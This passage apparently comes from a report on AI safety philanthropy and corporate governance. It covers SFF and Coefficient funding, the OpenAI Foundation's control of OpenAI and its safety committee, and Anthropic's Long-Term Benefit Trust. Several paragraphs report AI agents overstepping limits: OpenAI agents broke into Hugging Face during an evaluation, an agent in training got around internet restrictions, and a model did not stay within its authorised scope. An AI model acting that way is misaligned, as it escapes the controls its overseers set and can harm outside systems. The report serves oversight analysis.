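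Unlike SFF's panel, a permanent staff can follow an organisation for years, learn how much money it has left, and notice when its results disappoint. The critic of SFF complained that its recommenders lack information that professional grantmakers have. He also thought they paid too little attention to whether Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, would fund a project anyway. If it would, an SFF grant may only save Good Ventures money.

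A research group that Coefficient turns down has few other places to seek a comparable sum. If Coefficient's programme staff are wrong about which kind of research is useful, even without being biased, a large part of the field will be wrong with them, because researchers learn to propose what the main funder likes. The journalism about these funders also depends on them. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder, and SFF recommended $783,000 in 2025 for Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

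### When the donor's wealth is in AI

The sums may soon become much larger. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since done so.

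Much of this money would come from a few people. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, their pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. If the shares fell by 80%, the pledges would be worth about $7.6 billion.

Existing donors are exposed to an AI crash as well. Tallinn owns a large stake in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that both he and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI investments. Adding donors may therefore not make the field much safer financially, since a crash would hit most of them at once. One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. That is partly right, but the systems companies had already released would still need testing,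 and a research team that breaks up for lack of money takes years to rebuild.

Owning shares could also bias what donors fund. A shareholder in an AI company might choose to fund research that makes its products more trustworthy rather than campaigns that would slow the company down. Tallinn's stated priorities count against this bias in his case, since they include speed limits on training runs, liability laws and global off switches, any of which could reduce the value of his shares. A donor might also be biased towards believing that their own company is the responsible one, which would be much harder to detect from a list of grants.

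The field suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund had launched that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, and within months it had promised more than $100 million. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

Some grantees also had to give back money. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover gifts the company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, even from recipients who knew of no wrongdoing. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, said it would return a $1.25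 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

A fall in Anthropic's share price could cut off future payments just as suddenly, but it would not expose grantees to claims like these, because the donors would have acquired their money honestly. SFF's matching pledges are partly a response to the risk of a sudden loss of funding, since they give recipients a reason to find other supporters.

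### What concentration buys

Defenders of concentrated giving mainly cite speed and expertise, and Redwood is the best example of both. OpenAI could call on outside investigators at short notice because someone had already paid for a team with the right skills, and no committee could have assembled one in the weeks after the breach.

SFF's main round takes about five months from the deadline to a decision, half the time the AI Safety Fund took. The speculation grants are much quicker and usually arrive within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, the advisers approved more than $8 million of them.

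Giving individuals this freedom may cost more than it seems to. In 2025 the early grants exceeded the panel's later recommendations by only $590,000. But this sum matches the excess for just seven organisations on SFF's published list, all of which the panel went on to support, so it apparently leaves out any organisation that got an early grant and then nothing from the panel. We would learn most about the advisers' mistakes from those cases.

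Expertise is a stronger argument for Coefficient than for SFF, whose recommenders are often new to grantmaking. SFF's supporters value its independence more than its expertise. Mowshowitz worries that new donors will give to large, cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes and miss small or strange opportunities. SFF protects against this by letting a single convinced judge fund a project. However, it has twelve judges but only one donor, so its funding still depends on that donor continuing to give.

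Habryka, one of the inventors of the S-process, is now trying to add the missing donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that would apply the method to several funders at once, every three months. The first round was to distribute roughly $20 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. When two funders support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and neither can veto the other's grants.

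The platform would still draw on the same small group of people. Its evaluators include Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the platform and was in line for $1.3 million from SFF in 2025. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct on their advice, which pays them for their time but also gives them a reason to argue for spending more. In a field this small, the people who understand the work best usually know those doing it, and a funder who excluded all of them would lose much of the expertise.

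Lightcone Commons has one sanction that SFF lacks. Funders have two months to pay after a round is final, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from all future rounds. Evaluators whose projects turn out badly face no equivalent penalty, although funders may stop listening to them.

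## The OpenAI Foundation's control of a developer and its safety grants

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and also makes grants. On paper, it can both pay for safety research and order a company to hold back a model, while Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz can do only the first. The foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so delaying a single product could cost it far more than it gives away in a year.

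### How a charity came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its application for tax-exempt status, it described plans for an agent that could play many games and a robot that could do housework, and reported no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

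The charity's own activities then shrank, with expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The board had very little charitable work left to oversee, but it controlled what became one of the world's most valuable start-ups. The directors' duty was to the mission, which OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024 gives as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) "benefits all of humanity".

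### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. They needed no one else's approval, and no investor could veto the decision, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Investors still pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By 22 November the board had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of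 the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

The board gave way, though no court or regulator had overruled it, because the company's value lay largely in employees who were free to leave. At Microsoft, they could have built much the same systems outside the nonprofit's control. The directors had also published no evidence that might have won over the staff or the public.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority and because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how a well-documented technical finding would fare, but much better evidence that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when the whole workforce can leave with him.

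### The October 2025 agreements

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to leave the nonprofit with shares and charitable projects but no control of the business. OpenAI later agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the proposal in court. In October 2025 neither objected to the revised plan. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

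The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it lost its claim to profits above the old cap. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former employees helped to organise, argues that OpenAI has disclosed too little about the warrant and the old caps for anyone to judge whether the exchange was fair.

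The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue new shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives him time to go to court but does not let him veto the change.

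The wording on removing directors is weaker because the memorandum gives the Foundation "the power and authority" to remove them but omits the word "sole". Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That threshold falls as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director might hesitate to anger investors who can vote them out.

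Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The California Attorney General's memorandum allows them to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The rule is unusually strict, but which decisions it covers is open to argument. Not For Private Gain faults it for not expressly covering lobbying, for example, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

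### The committee that can halt a release

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI safety, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

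This gives the committee much more power than most outside evaluators have. But its detailed powers are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that is apparently not public, and the memorandum preserves "current practice" without describing it. The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases. It also oversees development, so it could perhaps order a pause in training as a safety measure, but neither attorney general's text states this explicitly. Unreleased systems can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

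The committee may also depend on the company for its evidence. The Foundation can demand the company's research, models and staff free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what the Foundation reasonably needs. This access is generous, but the staff who help the committee would still have careers at the company. The engineering standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow would require more independence than this arrangement provides.

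When Kolter joined the committee in 2024, its other members included Altman, according to OpenAI, though Altman left soon afterwards. Some of the company's technical experts also sat on it at first. In September 2024 OpenAI reduced the committee to outside directors, which left Kolter as its only AI researcher. Paul Christiano joined him in September 2026. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the American government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

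The committee is hard to judge that way. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could give Rosenbacke and colleagues the name of its chair and the date it received its powers, but it has not told the public how many decisions it has changed or given an example of a stop it ordered.

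### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring was completed, the Foundation and the company had the same board members except for Kolter, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organise the campaign against the restructuring, argues that this overlap seriously undermines the Foundation's power over the company's directors, since the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did impose a decision when it dismissed Altman, but it backed down so quickly that the episode supports Weissman's view more than it weakens it.

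The attorneys general addressed the overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards with fairly modest conditions. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Delaware also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board.

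Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition. California's may be harder to meet because it requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. Read literally, the condition required someone who was already a director to leave the company's board by late October 2026, though the attorney general may not insist on that reading. The OpenAI Foundation says two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined OpenAI's "boards", which would increase the overlap if it means both the nonprofit's and the company's.

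When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation responded to such doubts by citing his record as an independent voice and the part the attorneys general played in designing the structure. It said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". That is a good reason to appoint Christiano, but it does not answer the objection to the directors who sit on both boards.

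Kolter gets the company's information and attends its meetings without owing a second set of duties, and other Foundation directors could do the same. This weakens a better defence of the overlap, which is that shared directors know what is happening inside the company, while a separate board might learn only what the managers chose to tell it.

### From $7.6 million to a promised $25 billion

In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. This included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, then at the Meridian Institute, and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer. The Berkeley grant was for "superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling systems much more capable than people. The two grants made up about a quarter of the year's giving.

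The Foundation was far richer in the next year's tax filing, which the press reported in December 2026. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on a filing that the New York Times obtained.

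The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most about $1 million for everything else, including any safety research. The Foundation probably spent more on safety in 2024, when its grants totalled less than a fifth as much.

The Foundation's 2025 grants equalled about 0.025% of its year-end assets. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion. The rule does not apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The comparison is also a little unfair because the Foundation received its new stake only two months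 before year-end, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

The Foundation has promised much larger sums. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网.

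The Foundation's totals do not show how much of this money will pay for AI safety. According to Observer, AI resilience covers the safety of models, the protection of young users, and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. A larger resilience budget could therefore go mainly to pandemic preparedness. Some of the new money is for other purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (October 2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism.

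Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the resilience programme. He knows the technology well, but researchers who suspect a serious flaw in OpenAI's methods would have to ask one of its founders for money to investigate it. OpenAI itself argues that the field needs independent teams that test diverse assumptions, and that AI companies have no special advantage in many useful kinds of research. An outside panel for grants that concern OpenAI's own models would fit that argument better.

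### When caution costs the charity money

If the committee halted a release and OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, the Foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion in value, based on figures for the end of 2025. That is 14 times its pledge for 2026 and about 340 times what it gave away in 2025. The Foundation's board is responsible for both the grant budget and safety, so its directors would have a reason to release the model to protect the budget even if they had a reason to wait because of the danger.

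The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions does not fully remove this conflict, because the grants also serve the mission. A director could believe that an extra $14 billion for curing diseases would do humanity more good than a delay that prevents an unlikely accident. The ban on considering stockholders' financial interests should exclude that argument, since the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director can vote for a release on those grounds and give other reasons.

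Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this worse by rewarding speed. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so a delay of a few months would hardly matter at the start. It would matter much more near the 2040 deadline if the share price were still just short of the target. The price could also reach the target years earlier. By November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That is two and a half times the company's implied value at the restructuring, but the price of each share will have risen by less because the company has issued new ones.

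Owning shares also gives the Foundation a reason to be careful, since a disaster involving an OpenAI model would reduce their value. This incentive is strongest for accidents that people would quickly trace to OpenAI, and weak for harm that appears years later or falls mainly on people who cannot sue.

OpenAI argues that keeping both equity and control lets the Foundation's giving grow with the company's success, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is probably true, but the Foundation does not seem to need both. Its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it could apparently sell much of its other stock and invest the proceeds elsewhere. A sale would be easier once OpenAI lists its shares, which investors expect in 2027. After selling, the Foundation would have fewer votes to protect a director whom other shareholders wanted to remove, but it would have much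 less to lose from a halted release.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced that it had put a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

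The committee clearly had the power to stop that release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, cited a TechCrunch article reporting that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, including the earlier GPT-6 Astra. If so, it must at least have allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the committee ordered the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, approved a decision that executives had already made, or never had to consider the matter. Its role in the training pauses is also unclear, and its written powers over them are less explicit. By 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views.

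If executives stopped the work themselves, they deserve credit for caution, but the committee's power remains untested, and the executives could also restart the work on their own. If the committee overruled them, that would be the best evidence yet that the Foundation's control is real, and OpenAI would have good reason to publish it. By December the company was expanding access to its models again, under an agreement with SpaceX that covered Astra and Sol 6.2. Outsiders would need to know both who ordered the stop and who approved the restart.

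### Who can take the Foundation to court

Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, sued it for $150 billion and accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A federal jury rejected the case because he had sued too late, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

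More shareholders will be able to sue once OpenAI is listed. Delaware law currently requires them to hold 2% of the company, a stake worth about $25 billion, whereas a $2 million stake is enough in a listed company. But investors seem more likely to complain that OpenAI was too cautious than that it was reckless.

The public therefore depends mainly on the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. In California, members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff every quarter. The office can take a breach of the memorandum to court in San Francisco. This oversight meets Bovens's conditions for accountability better than anything the AI Safety Fund's companies or Tallinn face, because a public official can question the directors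 and seek a court order against them.

The attorney general would also need the technical knowledge to judge whether a release was safe. The memorandum lets him hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. If he doubted the committee's decision to allow a release, he would have to pay for technical advice some other way.

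## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the choice of directors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. The Trust's few members have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose no money if it delayed a model, whereas a delay at OpenAI could cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars. But the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. They can only give advice and change who sits on the board.

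### A trust without beneficiaries

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust in 2023 as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The Trust has the same aim as the company, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But trustees must also make sure that Anthropic balances this aim with shareholders' profits and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trustee could therefore accept a small danger for a large profit without obviously breaching any duty. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule, since they must disregard shareholders when they decide on safety.

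Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have picked their own successors, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers have described a way to dismiss a trustee mid-term, so it seems the other trustees would normally remove one by not reappointing them.

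The trustees can ask for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work that would clearly cost far more than it was worth to the Trust. The trustees also receive advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the business, but it is unclear whether these include releasing a model.

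### The trustees and the directors they elected

Neil Buddy Shah, who has a background in global health, chairs the Trust. The other confirmed trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

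Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, may be a fifth trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had joined, and Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that he was still a trustee in July. If he has since left, the Trust has a vacancy.

None of the four confirmed trustees became known for AI safety research. The original five included Paul Christiano, who became known for his work in that field and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

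Two founding trustees left in January 2026, and the Trust apparently had only three members until Bernanke joined in July. These vacancies mattered because the Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board during those months.

The Trust elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, software executive Jay Kreps, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It almost certainly also chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who worked in the first Trump White House. Anthropic (2026) did not specify who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment in February. But Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes a statement from April that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. A majority of the seven-member board is four, so the statement is true only if the Trust appointed Liddell.

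### What public investors bought

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and early trading valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic had to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the sale. It filed one on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. The statement divides Anthropic's common stock into five classes, as Financial Express reported.

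| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general shareholder matters |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
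| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three. Two of them are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Anthropic had not named the third when Reuters saw an early copy of the filing in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

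Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes for those three seats, so it can fill all of them, and public investors can't elect a director without the LLC's agreement. Its members are the seven co-founders, each with one vote. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them can decide how it votes.

UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Class F and Class T shares carry no right to profits and that issuing more shares will not dilute their votes. The Trust is more secure in this respect than the OpenAI Foundation, which becomes less able to protect a director from other shareholders as its stake shrinks.

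Because the Trust, a single shareholder, elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trustees can apparently elect directors without the committee's approval, but if they rely on it for candidates, she will help choose the people who supervise her.

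### How the Trust could lose its powers

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described the arrangement as an experiment and included ways to change it. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision that Anthropic called a "failsafe" and Fortune (2026) calls a "kill switch".

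Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of that supermajority in 2023, though they said it would grow as the Trust gained power. Press reports on the registration statement also omit the figure and do not say whether the founders' Class F votes count towards it.

If the founders' Class F votes count, no one can abolish the Trust without the founders, because all other shares carry only 49.9% of the vote. To abolish it, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes under a two-thirds threshold, or about 70% under an 85% threshold. They already hold some of those votes, since they also own about 10% of the company. If the Class F votes do not count, the Trust's survival depends more on outside investors, who bought shares in the hope of a profit.

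The founders' control is meant to end eventually. Class F will start to phase out when no more than two co-founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC. Once it is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly. The filing also covers the case where the Class T share passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules, but only shareholders could sue them for failing to.

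### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Such committees usually question managers about major risks and advise the other directors. Reports on the filing name the committee's members but do not describe its powers, so it is unclear whether it can delay a release. OpenAI's corresponding committee has written authority to do so.

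The trustees can remove Narasimhan and, if they elected him, Liddell, so the committee has good reason to listen to the trustees. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and should know how to judge whether evidence of safety is good enough. But neither man is an AI researcher, and they would need help from Anthropic's staff or outside experts to find out whether a test measures what its designers claim.

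### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. The trustees think it might help criminals break into hospital computers and want three more months of testing. Managers believe the existing safeguards are adequate and estimate that the delay would cost 5% of a quarter's revenue.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so the delay would cost about $850 million. Its operating loss that quarter was $567 million, and the delay would have raised it to about $1.4 billion if costs had stayed the same. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But managers would also worry about losing customers to rivals, about the share price, and about paying for some $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing.

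The trustees would first have to learn about the danger. If a release did not trigger their right to advance notice, they would have to ask for the test results, which is difficult if nobody has told them about a worrying test. Anthropic would have little excuse to refuse, because safety tests seldom contain customers' secrets. The trustees could then ask Anthropic to pay for a second opinion, or speak to the embedded evaluators it has promised to admit.

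Next, the trustees would try to persuade the managers, and then Narasimhan and Liddell. They could not give either director orders, because directors have their own legal duty to balance profit with the company's purpose. If all four directors elected by the Trust agreed with the trustees, they could outvote the other three and postpone the release. If one of the four sided with the managers, the proposal would lose four to three.

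The trustees could remove that director, but the board would be split three to three until they elected a successor. A tie would normally defeat the proposal, so the managers could go ahead with the release. If all four favored the release and the trustees removed them together, the only directors left would be the Amodeis and the third person elected with the founders' votes. The trustees would therefore need replacements ready before they removed anyone.

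Anthropic has not given a timetable for replacing directors. Legally, a replacement might take only a day if the company's charter lets the Trust act without a meeting, but finding someone suitable would probably take much longer. In July Anthropic was planning to add another trustee, and Stubbs joined in October. It would be harder to recruit a director who understood the test results and was willing to join during a dispute. If the trustees began looking only after they saw the results, they would probably not have new directors in place by the release date. The new directors could still withdraw the model, but they could not undo any break-ins it had already made easier.

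The trustees could not at any stage order Anthropic to stop. They could not dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out, although a board majority could. They also probably could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because the Trust's one share falls far short of the stake Delaware law requires. An investor with about 24,100 ordinary shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, would have qualified to sue.

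Even a successful vote might not settle the dispute. Anthropic's founders could not vote out the Trust's directors, but they could resign, and many employees might follow, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. The trustees would have to decide whether a three-month delay was worth that risk.

### Does an unused power protect the mission?

Anthropic's case for the Trust depends partly on the trustees' lack of a financial interest. This removes one reason to approve a dangerous release, but it does not make them well informed or willing to quarrel with people they work with closely. A trustee who often disagrees with the others can also lose their seat within a year. The ban on trustees owning shares does not extend to the founders on the board. The seven co-founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost them about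 $7.5 billion on paper, though they have pledged most of this wealth to charity.

No conflict between the trustees and Anthropic's managers has become public. A defender of the Trust could argue that the power to replace directors works best when nobody has to use it. A chief executive who expects to lose a board vote will change the plan beforehand, just as governments often drop bills they expect parliament to defeat, and outsiders would then see no dismissals or public arguments.

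To tell whether the trustees influence managers or just approve everything, we would need examples of decisions that managers changed because of the trustees' advice. Anthropic has made some cautious decisions, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not developing image or video generators. But in its filing, Anthropic explains the decision about generators partly as a way to save computing power for research and safety, and there is no public evidence that the trustees influenced either decision.

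In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by two Nobel laureates among others, that accused the company of abandoning its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The trustees did not publicly object to the change.

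When Anthropic changed the policy, the Trust's directors held at most three of the six board seats, short of a majority, and the Trust seems to have had only three trustees. Since April its directors could have outvoted the others and restored the promise, but they have not. They may have had a good reason, since a company that pauses alone might give less careful rivals the lead. They may also have won concessions in private. But the case shows that Anthropic can drop a specific safety promise without the Trust publicly treating this as a breach of the mission.

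On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The trustees could hold him to this through the board, but they would have to decide how much confidence is enough.

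The structure does a lot to protect the mission from outside investors, who can't replace the directors if they lose patience with a delay. It does much less to protect it from mistakes that the founders and trustees share. The trustees depend on the company for most of their information, consult its chief executive about their successors, and may well have joined because they already trusted its leaders. If the founders and trustees all underestimate a danger, nobody else can change the board's majority.

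### Who can question the trustees

The trustees answer mainly to one another, because they decide each year whether each of them stays. Morley and colleagues add that Anthropic can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not say how large the stake must be or how long it must be held.

This satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability in a limited way, since a court could demand an explanation and order the trustees to act. But only the company that the trustees oversee or its investors could bring the case, and they are more likely to object to caution than to recklessness, as at OpenAI. A shareholder worried about safety could complain of recklessness instead, but would need a large enough stake and evidence.

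The Trust's purpose is the long-term benefit of the public, but the public apparently has no way to enforce that purpose. The attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, and they do not appear to have the same role for Anthropic's Trust. No public official is known to have a right to question Anthropic's trustees about a release they allowed.

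## OpenAI's payment for the FrontierMath test

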